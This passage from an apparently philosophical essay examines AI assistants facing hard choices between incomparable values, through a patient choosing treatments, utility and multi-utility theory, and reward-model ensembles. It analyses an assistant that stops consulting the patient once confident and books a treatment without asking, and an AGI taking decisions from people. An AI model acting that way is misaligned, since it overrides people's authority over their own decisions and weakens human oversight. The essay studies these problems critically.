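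The case against predicting the patient's choice needs only the claim that the patient's preference did not exist beforehand. It does not depend on the stronger claim that people can create reasons by an act of will, which critics may doubt, saying that the patient has merely formed a preference. Suppose the assistant can forecast with 95 per cent accuracy which treatment the patient would commit to. When it books B because of that forecast, the patient has not yet committed to either treatment. The assistant has acted on a reason for favouring B over A that does not yet exist and that only the patient could supply.

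How much the patient loses is less clear. People also commit to things they did not choose, such as the children they happen to have, so a patient who did not choose treatment B could still commit to the active life it allows. Chang says committing is optional. People can instead "drift" into an option, perhaps because it is easy or will please their parents, and she considers that just as rational. She thinks even choosing a haircut or a toaster oven can be a hard choice. Her theory explains what people can do by choosing for themselves, but does not imply that they must do it every time.

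### Wang's Resolution Problem

Kangyu Wang's Resolution Problem is that an AI agent could not resolve a hard choice even if it recognised one. It could pick at random or apply a rule its designers supplied, but Wang says that no known technique lets machine learning agents settle such a choice by deliberating, because they cannot change their own goals. The patient can make the commitment by coming to care more about staying active, and choose B for that reason. An agent that gives years and mobility fixed weights has no comparable way to revise them.

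Laitinen and Sahlgren reach a similar conclusion from Chang's theory. They argue that robots lack the "normative powers" needed to create reasons by an act of will. They also doubt that designers or users could make the commitments for them, since people would struggle to settle in advance every puzzling case an autonomous robot might meet. A patient could tell the assistant that they had committed to an active life, and it could use that commitment to choose exercise classes and a ground-floor flat. But it would again be unable to choose if two of the patient's commitments conflicted in a way nobody had foreseen.

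The Resolution Problem affects systems that act alone, but not an assistant that only gives advice, because the patient can then resolve the choice. Letting systems that act alone change their own goals would also create a safety problem, since they might stop serving the people they were built for. Designers therefore have a reason to leave the problem unsolved and let people resolve their own hard choices.

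### Why a confident assistant stops asking

The off-switch calculation showed that an assistant has less incentive to defer as it becomes more certain what people want. Wright reports Russell's view that an advanced machine could never be certain of our objectives, so it would always have some incentive to seek guidance. But that incentive may be too small to outweigh the trouble of asking.

Suppose the wrong treatment would reduce the patient's reward by 10 points, and answering a question would reduce it by 0.2 because they are tired. If the assistant is 70 per cent sure that the patient prefers B, booking B without asking loses an average of 3 points, so asking is better. At 99 per cent, booking without asking loses an average of only 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 lost by asking. The assistant therefore stops asking once it is more than 98 per cent sure.

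The assistant consults the patient only because it is unsure what the patient would choose, so better predictions remove its reason to ask. A Kantian would say this is the wrong kind of reason, because the patient has the same right to decide whether the assistant is 70 or 99 per cent sure of the answer, just as Bob's refusal counts whether or not his doctor predicted it.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a future in which an artificial general intelligence acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. It would then be illogical for people to decide for themselves and get worse results. He compares this outcome to placing the entire human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who cannot make decisions in their own interests.

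The comparison overlooks that a conservatorship depends on the person's inability to decide, not on the guardian's greater ability. Bob can still refuse the tube, even though his doctor knows far more medicine than he does. If societies keep that distinction, better machines would not by themselves justify taking decisions away from competent adults. Krook would answer that people may hand over the decisions anyway, because machines decide better and letting them do so is less tiring.

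### Can a preference for choosing solve the problem?

Preferences over complete futures, as Russell describes them, can already include the wish to decide for oneself. In Groll's example, Ernest may want Sabina to pay his debts only if he has given her permission. If she pays without it, she acts against his will after all. Similarly, if the patient loses 1 point by being left out of the decision, the assistant should ask no matter how sure it is, because asking takes away only 0.2.

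This deals with the shrinking incentive, at least for patients who care about deciding, and explains much of what seems wrong with booking B in secret. It does not satisfy someone who thinks the patient has authority over the decision, because the assistant is still like the doctor who weighs Bob's refusal as one factor among others. It would stop asking if answering questions became tiring enough for the patient. A very large penalty for leaving the patient out would make the assistant's behaviour harder to distinguish from respect for that authority. The dispute would then be about its reasons, and it is unclear how much a machine's reasons matter to a patient who can rely on it to ask.

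### Delegation

The argument for choosing for oneself would go too far if it implied that people should never rely on machines. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, describes a busy woman, Sarah, who asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. She keeps her autonomy because she asked him freely and knew what she was asking. The same is true of delegating a task to an AI system. A patient who understands the treatments and tells the assistant to pick one has exercised their authority over the decision.

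Prunkl sets two requirements for autonomy. Authenticity requires that people's beliefs and values are their own and not the result of manipulation. Agency requires that people can make and carry out important decisions, with meaningful options to choose from. A recommendation algorithm that manipulates people into spending longer on a social media platform threatens authenticity, and an automated refusal of a loan can threaten agency. In neither case has the person freely handed over a task. Dependence alone does not undermine autonomy, since everyone depends on electricity and other people. But Prunkl admits that it is harder to call a choice voluntary when someone has no practical alternative. If Sarah could not have found time to shop, it is less clear that she chose to ask John.

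Banning machines from making decisions for people would also prevent some welcome help. Chang, a leading critic of current AI design, opposes such a ban. She doubts that any government could enforce one worldwide, and notes that algorithms already decide what news people read and whether they qualify for a mortgage. Enoch describes cases where requiring actual consent would be harmful, such as that of an unconscious patient. In another case, a person is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and the only bystander who knows about the danger does not share a language with them. The bystander may be right to hold the person back, who would presumably agree if they knew about the danger.

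Chang would have machines present hard choices to people and handle other decisions themselves. She told Cherwell that this would be expensive but is necessary for alignment. But if choosing a toaster can be a hard choice, an assistant that presented every hard choice would be exhausting. It would need to know which ones the person wanted to make, and the simplest way to find out is to let them say which decisions they are delegating.

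### Consent instead of inferred good

In a 2019 post listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Consent* page, the researcher Abram Demski suggests that a helpful machine should act only with people's informed consent, instead of working out what they value and optimising for it. He imagines a golem that hates every moment of its life but sincerely believes that it loves living. A machine that served the golem's underlying preferences might kill it. A machine that respected the golem's autonomy might talk to it about what it wants, but would not kill it or try to convince it that it wants to die.

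Demski's household robot does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants it to act and understands the consequences. The owner can give it permission to ask clarifying questions or discuss how it could help. Even then, it would not pry into the owner's private life to learn what they value, because someone who agrees to discuss tasks would not expect it to. The robot does not need explicit consent for every movement. For example, it can add cream to the owner's coffee if it knows they take it. But it should be more confident before inferring consent to anything important.

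An advocate of value learning can object that a machine that learned people's values properly would already respect their autonomy as much as they wanted. Demski answers that the learning may go wrong. A machine that needs people to understand what they are agreeing to is less likely to surprise them with a disastrous interpretation of their wishes, or to change those wishes to suit itself.

His proposal still requires the robot to model what people believe and want, so it keeps many of the difficulties of learning values. Even a trip to buy bananas can eventually change which cities hurricanes destroy, so the robot has to decide which consequences its owner must understand. Requiring consent also raises problems, because babies cannot consent to a nappy change and an action that affects the whole future might need everyone's consent.

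Inferred consent could also bring back the original problem. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure the patient would agree to B might count that as consent. To prevent this, the designers would have to distinguish evidence that the patient has agreed from a prediction that the patient would agree. Past instructions about cream are evidence of a standing permission, but the patient has never given the assistant permission to choose a treatment, so it has to ask.

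Asking someone may not be enough if the assistant can predict their answer to each phrasing of the question. *Consent across power differentials* (Kumar, 2024) compares this to babysitting a child when you know from experience what they will notice, feel and ask for in any situation you create. You could produce any sign that you are respecting the child's wishes, perhaps without meaning to. This difficulty remains even if the more powerful party acts out of love.

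Suppose the assistant knows that the patient will choose B if it first describes a walk in the hills, and A if it first mentions the grandchildren. It has to mention one of them first, and a random order would only leave the patient's choice to chance. It could present the options in several ways, tell the patient that the order affects their answer, and encourage them to talk to someone else. Kumar stresses that people also need ways to object and change their minds later, when they notice things they could not have anticipated. That is possible for many decisions, but a treatment such as an amputation cannot be undone.

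## Does it matter that computers use discrete representations?

People who doubt that machines can handle human values sometimes argue that values shade into one another, while digital computers work with separate symbols. This objection can mean that a computer has only finitely many states, that the people who give feedback to train AI systems choose from a few fixed labels, or that programmers write rules that divide values into sharp categories. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

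### Finite storage

A computer has to round years and mobility to some number of digits, so it can distinguish only finitely many treatments. Rounding hides small differences, but the computer can still rank the rounded treatments. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set can be represented by a utility function. The same is true of a countable set, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.

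In the proof, the options are numbered, and option *n* has a weight of 1/2ⁿ. Each option's utility is the total weight of all the options ranked below it. If the patient prefers X to Y, then Y and everything below it are ranked below X, so X has a higher utility. If the patient is indifferent between them, the same options are ranked below both, so their utilities are equal.

A complete and transitive ranking can lack a utility function when the options vary on continuous scales, which computers do not have. The economist Gerard Debreu gave an example in 1954. It fits the patient who always puts years first and uses mobility only to break ties, if both vary on a continuous scale. For each length of life, this patient prefers a mobility of 10 to a mobility of 0, so a utility function would need a gap between the utilities of those two options. Gaps for different lengths of life could not overlap,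 because a longer life always ranks higher. Every gap contains a fraction, so each possible length of life would need a different fraction, which is impossible because fractions are countable and the points on a continuous scale are not. The problem comes from the order of the options rather than their number, because a square has exactly as many points as a line, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out.

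With rounded values, a single score can always put length of life ahead of mobility. Suppose the hospital records life in whole months and mobility in whole points from 0 to 10, and the score is 11 times the months plus the mobility. An extra month adds 11, which is more than the 10 that the largest loss of mobility could subtract. A scores 96 × 11 + 2 = 1,058, A+ scores 1,124 and B scores 403. Although the formula gives a month the same weight as 11 points of mobility, it never trades one for the other, because nobody can gain more than 10 points. If the hospital recorded days instead, a month would need about 30 times the weight, and on a continuous scale no weight would be large enough.

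Finite storage therefore does not stop a computer from representing a ranking, and in Debreu's example it helps.

### Strict priority under risk

Risk reintroduces continuous scales, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the patient who puts years first also compares gambles by their average years, and looks at average mobility only if those are equal. They can have A for certain or try a new operation. If it succeeds, they get (8, 7), which gives them as many years as A and much better mobility. If it fails, they get (3, 7), the same as B.

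The continuity axiom requires some chance of success at which the patient finds the operation exactly as good as A, but there isn't one. The patient refuses the operation if there is any risk of failure, because it then gives fewer years on average, but prefers it to A if there is no risk.

The weighted sum gets this wrong. It scores (8, 7) at 1,063 and (3, 7) at 403, so it accepts the operation once the chance of success is above about 99.2 per cent. A larger weight moves this threshold closer to 100 per cent but never reaches it. If designers rounded every probability to a tenth of a per cent, they could find a weight that worked, such as 10,001 a month, but it would fail as soon as someone considered a smaller risk.

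Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if someone's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, each outcome can be assigned a list of numbers rather than a single number. To compare two lotteries, you average the first numbers of each lottery's outcomes, and go on to the second numbers only if those averages are equal, much as a dictionary orders words. These lists are called lexicographic utilities. They are non-Archimedean, which means that no amount of a lower-priority value adds up to even the smallest amount of a higher-priority one.

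Shakerinava and colleagues apply this to safety. They assume one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative, and prove that two numbers are then enough to rank the gambles. One tracks the chance of avoiding the disaster, and the other tracks the expected utility of everything else. In one of their examples, a machine has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe area. If designers give it a fixed penalty for time spent in that area, it crosses part of the area to save time, whereas with lexicographic utilities it goes round. Benavoli and colleagues use the same mathematics to give shutdown instructions strict priority over whatever task a machine is doing.

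Strict priority is an extreme attitude, though. The patient would refuse the operation over a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, and would consider mobility only when two treatments gave exactly the same average length of life. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives nobody can trade off may be uncommon in practice, and that lexicographic problems are still hard to solve. A single utility number fails only for someone whose priority stays strict however small the risk. Adding a second number fixes this, and a digital computer can store it as easily as the first.

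### Labels that flatten values

Training data cause a more practical problem. A rater who picks the better of two responses gives one yes-or-no answer, whatever they had in mind. Ratings collected by Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, show how much this can hide. They asked one group of people to rate 68 sentences for morality and another group to rate the same sentences for grammar, both from −10 to 10. Two of the sentences scored as follows:

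| Sentence | Morality | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| "I donating my kidney save a stranger's life." | 9.53 | −3.71 |
| "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients." | −8.14 | 8.21 |

Suppose a form showed two sentences, the first describing a better deed and the second written with better grammar, and asked only which was better. A rater thinking about the deed would pick the first, and a rater thinking about the grammar would pick the second. Both answers would be sensible, but the label would not record which value the rater had judged. A reward model trained on a mixture of these answers would learn a blend of morality and grammar that might match nobody's view.

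Yes-or-no answers can record a value to any desired precision (ten of them can distinguish 1,024 levels), so limiting raters to two options per question is not the root problem. Asking about morality and grammar separately would recover most of the information lost by asking a single question, although designers would have to know which values to ask about. The complaint about labels therefore applies to any form that omits a question that matters, including one that gives raters no way to say that two responses are incomparable.

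### Judgement without rules

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) argues that nobody could write down what a kind person knows. A kind person must be sensitive to fairness as well as to people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right to something, even though another person will be upset. McDowell thinks the same is true of every other virtue, and that no code could cover all the ways these considerations combine. However subtle the rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong, even to the person who wrote them.

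He also doubts that a general ranking of concerns would help. Suppose a friend is in trouble on the night of a good party. Someone who misses the party to comfort the friend sees the friend's trouble as what matters here, without consulting a rule that ranks friendship above fun. McDowell adds that for a virtuous person, the decisive reason "silences" the others instead of outweighing them. When courage requires someone to stay, the danger is no reason to run. A weighted sum that always gives danger some weight would misdescribe how that person thinks.

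McDowell argues that we can't explain why we trust people to judge consistently by supposing that they have a rule in their heads, even one nobody has managed to state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone adding 2 each time continues the series correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008. Nothing they wrote before 1,000 could have ruled this out. McDowell thinks our trust rests on a shared human nature and way of life, which lead people to see the same cases as similar. Since even arithmetic depends on this, he sees no reason to think less of moral judgement for lacking a formula.

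The argument relies on McDowell's view that real kindness always leads to the right act. Someone might hold instead that kindness is a reason that stronger reasons can outweigh. The rule "if an act is kind, that counts in its favour" might then have no exceptions. But it would not settle how much kindness counts in each case, so we could codify the list of values but would still need judgement to weigh them.

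Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, had been making a related argument against AI research since 1965. He thought that beginners follow rules and experts mostly do not. A learner may change gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road. Dreyfus believed that such skill depends on having a body and being involved in situations that matter to you, and that programs built from symbols and explicit rules would therefore never have it.

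The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, in the 1960s and was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. He raised a different objection in a 1976 book, which distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises deciding as a computation that someone could program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can take in emotions and other non-mathematical things. For the patient, working out that A+ comes top at an exchange rate of one year per point of mobility is deciding, while settling on that rate, or on having no rate, is choosing.

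In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that these may sometimes be correct. He says computers still "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their answers on a basis that no human being should accept.

### Values as learned directions

When these arguments appeared, programmers wrote the rules of most AI systems by hand. A language model instead learns from examples how to turn text into vectors, which are lists of often thousands of numbers. Researchers can look for a direction among these vectors that corresponds to a concept such as loyalty. A passage's vector can lie any distance along that direction, so the concept comes in degrees, with no sharp boundary, even though the computer rounds every number.

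In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the internal vectors of 14 models that represent care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the direction for care, they averaged a model's vectors for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The five directions were distinct and matched how people had labelled the moral content of Reddit posts. Adding one of them to a model's vectors as it ran shifted its moral judgements predictably, which shows that the directions affect behaviour. They were already present in models trained only to predict text. This is evidence against the idea that structured moral concepts require a body, although recognising loyalty in a passage takes much less skill than knowing when loyalty should come first.

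Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined conflicts between values in small open models. One of the 300 dilemmas involved a nurse who gave a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would have meant hours more agony. If a model represented this dilemma as a mixture of care and authority, the direction representing the dilemma would lie in the plane formed by the directions for those two values. On average, at the layer of the network where the fit was best, such planes accounted for only about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4 per cent for planes formed by unrelated values. The rest may encode something specific to each conflict, which would be consistent with McDowell's view that judging a situation is more than adding up separate concerns. Some of it may also be noise, because each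 type of dilemma had only 16 pairs of training examples.

Learned vectors can also blur values that people keep apart, the opposite of the fault that critics found in rules. When Cho and colleagues gave their sentences to Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, its moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. But its grammar ratings also correlated with its moral ratings, at 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people. It rated the grammar of two perfectly grammatical sentences at −3.77 for one about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 for one about paying for clean water. Reversing the moral direction inside the models made their ratings of grammar and price more accurate. The closed models in the study kept morality and grammar apart, but some of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, still rated objects as less valuable in sentences about wrongdoing. Most of the models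 were small or are now old, so the strongest current ones may do better.

A reward model loses more information by reducing a vector to one number than by rounding. That number can vary very finely, so if it leaves something out, it does so because it is a single number. An analogue machine with a single output would have the same defect.

McDowell's argument against listed rules does not apply to learned vectors, because they contain no list of rules. A trained model is still a formula in one sense, since its output follows mechanically from billions of stored numbers, but nobody could reason from those numbers as a principle. His argument does apply to the written principles that developers give their models. Zhang and colleagues found in their stress tests that some of these principles conflicted.

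The example of the series that goes wrong after 1,000 is a bigger problem for language models. Someone who had checked only Qwen's moral ratings would have had good reason to trust its grasp of value, and would not have expected it to rate a sentence's grammar lower because the sentence was wicked. A language model learns from records of human life without living one, so its users cannot rely on the shared way of life that McDowell thinks supports our trust in each other. He accepts that knowing the physical mechanism behind someone's behaviour could give scientific grounds for expecting it to continue, and studies of directions inside models could eventually provide such grounds. Until they do, anyone who agrees with McDowell about where trust in human judgement comes from still has reason to worry about trusting language models. Dreyfus's argument also still applies if good judgement needs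 a body and something at stake.

Weizenbaum's objection does not depend on how a machine represents values. An assistant that perfectly understood what independence means to the patient could still choose a treatment on grounds the patient had no way to dispute. In another passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he warned in 1972 that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, people have no basis for challenging it. His premise is that certain choices should be made by someone who can answer for them, and that premise applies equally to a machine with no digital parts.

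## Can a formal model leave some options unranked?

A single utility function ranks every pair of options, so it misdescribes a patient who finds treatments A and B incomparable. A set of utility functions can describe this patient better, because the model ranks one treatment above another only if every function in the set does, and leaves the pair unranked when the functions conflict. Economists call this a multi-utility representation and have worked out which preferences it fits.

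### Doing without completeness

Doubts about completeness are as old as expected utility theory. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who called it "very dubious" whether the axiom was a suitable idealisation. They also quote the economist Robert Aumann, who thought all the axioms described people badly but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

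*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed the first systematic utility theory that allows options to be unranked. If the patient prefers A+ to A, Aumann's utility function gives A+ the higher number, but a higher number does not imply a preference. The numbers therefore don't show whether the patient has ranked A against B. One of the theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) published a correction under the same title.

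Efe Ok recovered the missing information by giving each option a list of numbers. In *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (2002), Ok proved that such lists can represent preferences that are, in a certain sense, "not too incomplete". Two years later, Ok, Juan Dubra and Fabio Maccheroni extended the idea to lotteries.

### The multi-utility theorem

Their theorem concerns lotteries over a set of outcomes *Z*, which must be a compact metric space. Any finite list of treatments qualifies, and so does every combination of 0 to 40 years of life with a mobility of 0 to 10. Write *p* ≽ *q* if the patient finds lottery *p* at least as good as lottery *q*. Consider four conditions:

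- Every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- The relation is transitive.
- It satisfies independence.
- It is continuous, in the sense that if *p*ₙ ≽ *q*ₙ for every *n*, and the two sequences of lotteries converge to *p* and *q*, then *p* ≽ *q*.

The relation meets all four if and only if there is a set *U* of continuous utility functions on *Z* such that, for all lotteries *p* and *q*,

*p* ≽ *q* exactly when E(*u*, *p*) ≥ E(*u*, *q*) for every *u* in *U*

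where E(*u*, *p*) is the expected utility of *p* according to *u*. The patient prefers *p* if at least one function ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. They are indifferent if every function gives a tie. The lotteries are incomparable if one function favours *p* and another favours *q*.

The proof is mostly geometry. Independence means that only the difference between two lotteries matters, so we can collect all the differences that the patient regards as no worse than no change. Adding two of these differences, or scaling one up, gives another, so they form a convex cone. Any closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function. If the patient's preferences are complete, a single half-space is enough.

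The patient's preferences also determine *U* almost completely. Two sets of functions represent the same preferences if and only if they become identical once we expand each to include every function we can make from its members by multiplying by positive numbers, adding constants, averaging and taking limits.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) covers infinite sets of outcomes, using lotteries that each have finitely many possible results. A theorem similar to the one for finite sets holds if the set of outcomes is countable, but if it is uncountable, some preferences meet the corresponding conditions and still have no expected multi-utility representation. This problem does not arise for a computer with finite storage.

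### The treatments under two weightings

Suppose the patient's set contains two functions, each a weighted sum of years and mobility.

| Weights on years and mobility | A (8, 2) | A+ (8.5, 2) | B (3, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Both weightings rank A+ above A, but they order A and B differently, and they still do when A+ replaces A. The model therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no single utility function can pass.

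A point of mobility is worth eight months of life under the first weighting and eighteen under the second. A large enough improvement does settle the choice. If a treatment with a mobility of 2 gave ten and a half years, it would tie with B under the second weighting and score much higher than B under the first, so the patient would prefer it.

Adding a third function that averages the first two with equal weights would not change the ranking, even though it scores A and B at 5 each and A+ at 5.25. The average ranks a pair the same way as the first two functions when they agree, and any pair on which they disagree is already unranked.

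The model can also represent the patient who could not decide between B and a risky operation when the operation's chance of success was between 60 and 90 per cent. Success leads to A and failure to the bad outcome D. Suppose both utility functions assign 1 to A and 0 to D, but the first assigns 0.6 to B and the second assigns 0.9. The operation's expected utility then equals its chance of success, so both functions rank it above B at 95 per cent and below B at 50 per cent. At 75 per cent, the first ranks the operation higher and the second ranks B higher.

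Without lotteries, the patient's ranking only has to be transitive for a set of utility functions to represent it. For each option, we write one function that gives 1 to everything at least as good as that option and 0 to everything else. Together, these functions reproduce the ranking, including which pairs it leaves unranked. *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) finds that even continuous representations need surprisingly weak conditions, unless the set has to be finite. But finding the smallest set is NP-hard, as *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) notes, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

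### Vectors, intervals and conditional preferences

Machine learning researchers get a similar result with vector-valued rewards, which give each option a separate score for each objective. In the model of Drago and colleagues, one course of action is clearly better only if it does better on some objective and no worse on any. Which options the model can rank depends on what the scores measure. If they are years and mobility, it cannot rank A against treatment C, which gives 7.9 years and full mobility. If they are the two weighted sums, C scores 8.74 and 9.16, well above A on both. The model then ranks C above A, which is the easy choice, and leaves only the hard choice open. Wang complained that a Pareto front could not do this.

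Interval models instead give each option a range of values. As with the exchange rates earlier, the ranges for A and A+ overlap, so comparing them doesn't show that A+ wins under each weighting. Interval models are better suited to limits of perception. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities differ by less than some threshold. Such a person might not notice the extra six months.

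Conditional preference networks record preferences that hold other things being equal. The patient might prefer a longer life, prefer more mobility, and want to recover at home if they can walk but in hospital if they cannot. The network ranks one option above another only if a series of single changes, each an improvement by these preferences, leads from the worse to the better. No such series connects a long life in bed with a short active one, so the network leaves them unranked. People can state these preferences without giving any numbers, but the network then cannot express how large an improvement would have to be to settle the choice.

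### Permissible orderings

The theorem starts from one person's preferences. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz (2021) use a similar structure to say which options are better. They begin with all the preference orderings that it would be permissible to have. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level. If the permissible orderings disagree about two options, neither is better and the two are not equally good.

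Hájek and Rabinowicz add that permissible orderings can disagree to different degrees. It seems impossible to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Comparing Einstein with Chopin is perhaps a little easier, and comparing him with Salieri is easy. If almost all permissible orderings favour one option, they call that option "almost better".

For the treatments, suppose every exchange rate from eight to eighteen months is permissible and we count them all equally. A beats B at rates below twelve months, which is 40 per cent of the range, and A+ beats B in 52 per cent. The extra six months therefore improves A's standing against B without settling the comparison. But these percentages depend on how we count. If we instead count every weight on years from 0.4 to 0.6 equally, they become 50 and about 62 per cent. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that their measure has no independent source.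 They choose it to fit the judgements they already make about the options, and attach importance only to features that all suitable measures share.

A system that acted whenever most orderings agreed could also go badly wrong, as their own example with four options shows:

| Ordering | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

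Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. Yet all three rank 4 below 1. Requiring a larger majority for each step does not rule this out. With 101 options and 100 orderings, each option can rank above the previous one in 99 of the orderings, and the last can still rank below the first in all 100. Requiring unanimity prevents this, because if every ordering ranks each option above the previous one, every ordering also ranks the last above the first.

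Hájek and Rabinowicz developed the idea to solve a puzzle about the value of very large populations. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) reply that solving the puzzle this way has serious drawbacks, though they think the idea may help with many other paradoxes.

### An ensemble of reward models

Wang builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of the orderings to members of a jury. An AI agent would contain several reward models that give its objectives slightly different weights. If all of them score one option highest, the agent prefers it. If all of them score the options equally, it is indifferent. If they conflict, it treats the choice as hard. Wang wants to preserve the disagreement between the models, whereas engineers often combine models by averaging or voting to get the most accurate answer.

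Wang also distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, a set of techniques for choosing well when the correct weights are unknown but assumed to exist. The ensemble allows for the possibility that there are no correct weights to discover.

In theory, this would solve the Identification Problem, because preference, indifference and incomparability each produce a different pattern of scores. But real reward models would almost never give exactly equal scores to two answers that say the same thing in different words, so the models could disagree about which is better and the agent would report a hard choice. The small-improvement test can help distinguish these near-ties from conflicts over values. If correcting one spelling mistake makes every model favour the same answer, the two answers were nearly equal. If the models still disagree after a substantial improvement, the conflict is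 more likely to be about values.

Wang does not test the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. The ensemble also works only if its models disagree because of the values at stake. Reward models can also disagree because they had too little training data, and the cause can't be identified from their scores alone.

### Parity or just incomparability?

A set of utility functions shows that A and B are unranked but not why. The same two weightings could describe a patient who finds the treatments on a par, one who thinks nobody can compare them, or one for whom "better" is vague. They could also describe an assistant that believes one exchange rate is correct but does not know which. Ruth Chang, in a passage Wang quotes, grants that some sophisticated technology already allows for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but says hard choices are a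 different phenomenon.

Chang has a deeper reason to be dissatisfied, because each function in the set fits a view of value that she rejects. *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* describes this "standard view" as having two parts. The first is that when we rank items by how much better one is than another, units of value can always measure the difference. The second is that every ranking uses only "better", "worse" and "equally good". Each function satisfies both parts, because it measures differences in its own units and ranks every pair. Someone who rejects the standard view will not accept that a set of such functions explains parity, even if the functions disagree with each other.

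A set of permissible orderings can distinguish some of these cases if the orderings may leave some pairs of options unranked. Hájek and Rabinowicz separate options that people may permissibly rank in different ways from options that nobody may permissibly rank. They suggest a person and a state of affairs as an example of the second kind. A set of ordinary utility functions cannot represent this distinction, because each function ranks every pair of options.

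The pattern of comparisons is enough for many purposes. For example, an assistant can warn the patient that neither treatment is better without knowing which explanation is right. But if a coin toss is an acceptable way to choose between incomparable options and not between options on a par, as Chang believes, the assistant needs information that the set doesn't contain before it picks at random.

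### Who decides which weights are permissible?

The choice of range affects the ranking as much as the choice of a single weight would. If the highest permissible rate were eleven months per point of mobility instead of eighteen, A would rank above B at every permissible rate, and the choice between them would no longer be hard. If every positive rate were permissible, the model would leave unranked any two treatments where one gave more years and the other more mobility, including A and C, even though that choice is easy. Designers who use a range instead of a single weight still have to justify its limits.

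The ends are also suspiciously sharp. With a mobility of 2, a treatment giving ten and a half years beats B, but one giving a day less does not. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow for this by letting the class of permissible orderings be vague, so that some options are borderline incomparable. They also let the more reasonable permissible orderings count for more.

Who determines the set depends on what it represents. If it represents the patient's preferences, the patient determines it. By the uniqueness part of the theorem, someone who knew all those preferences could work out the range of trade-offs without deciding which were reasonable. If the set represents what is better for the patient, somebody has to make an ethical judgement about which trade-offs a person may reasonably accept, and the patient may disagree with that judgement.

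An assistant should keep these sets separate. A patient who has thought it over and values a point of mobility at sixteen months has a complete ranking and prefers B, even if doctors consider any rate from eight to eighteen months reasonable. If the assistant used the doctors' range, it would tell this patient the choice is hard when they have already settled it. If it used only the patient's rate, it would hide that other people reasonably choose A.

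### What to do when the models disagree

Disagreement does not make every option acceptable. A+ beats A under both weightings, so the assistant should rule out A first. To decide between A+ and B, it can then ask the patient, pick at random or follow a default.

Asking the person has some mathematical support. Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game to people with several utility functions, where one action dominates another only if it is better on the functions taken together. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring to them is never dominated by acting at once or doing nothing. If the person does make mistakes and the robot treats its estimate of their utilities as certain, deferring is always dominated. If the person makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is dominated depends on the case. The theorem does not require the robot to ask, since the model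 leaves the robot's choice open when no action dominates.

Random choice is quick and needs few resources, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. It suits a choice between two holidays. But Wang points out that it breaks the causal link between an agent's reasons and its actions, which makes it harder to hold the agent accountable. A patient who asked why they had received B could be told only that it was chosen at random.

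A default works well if somebody has chosen it for good reasons. Software that leaves a patient on their current drug unless every weighting favours a change avoids pointless switching. But it also keeps one patient on a drug like A and another on a drug like B only because each was given that drug first. Doing nothing is a bad default for an untreated patient, because both A+ and B may be far better than no treatment.

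Asking is clearly the best of the three for the patient's decision, because there is time and the stakes are high. An agent that makes thousands of small choices a day will need defaults and random picks for most of them.

### Can someone exploit the gaps?

The main argument that rational preferences must be complete is a version of the money pump. Suppose the patient has a place booked for A+. The hospital offers to exchange it for B, and since the patient ranks neither above the other, they may accept. The hospital then offers to exchange B for A, which they also don't rank. If they accept both offers, they have gone from A+ to A and lost six months of life for nothing, though neither exchange went against their preferences.

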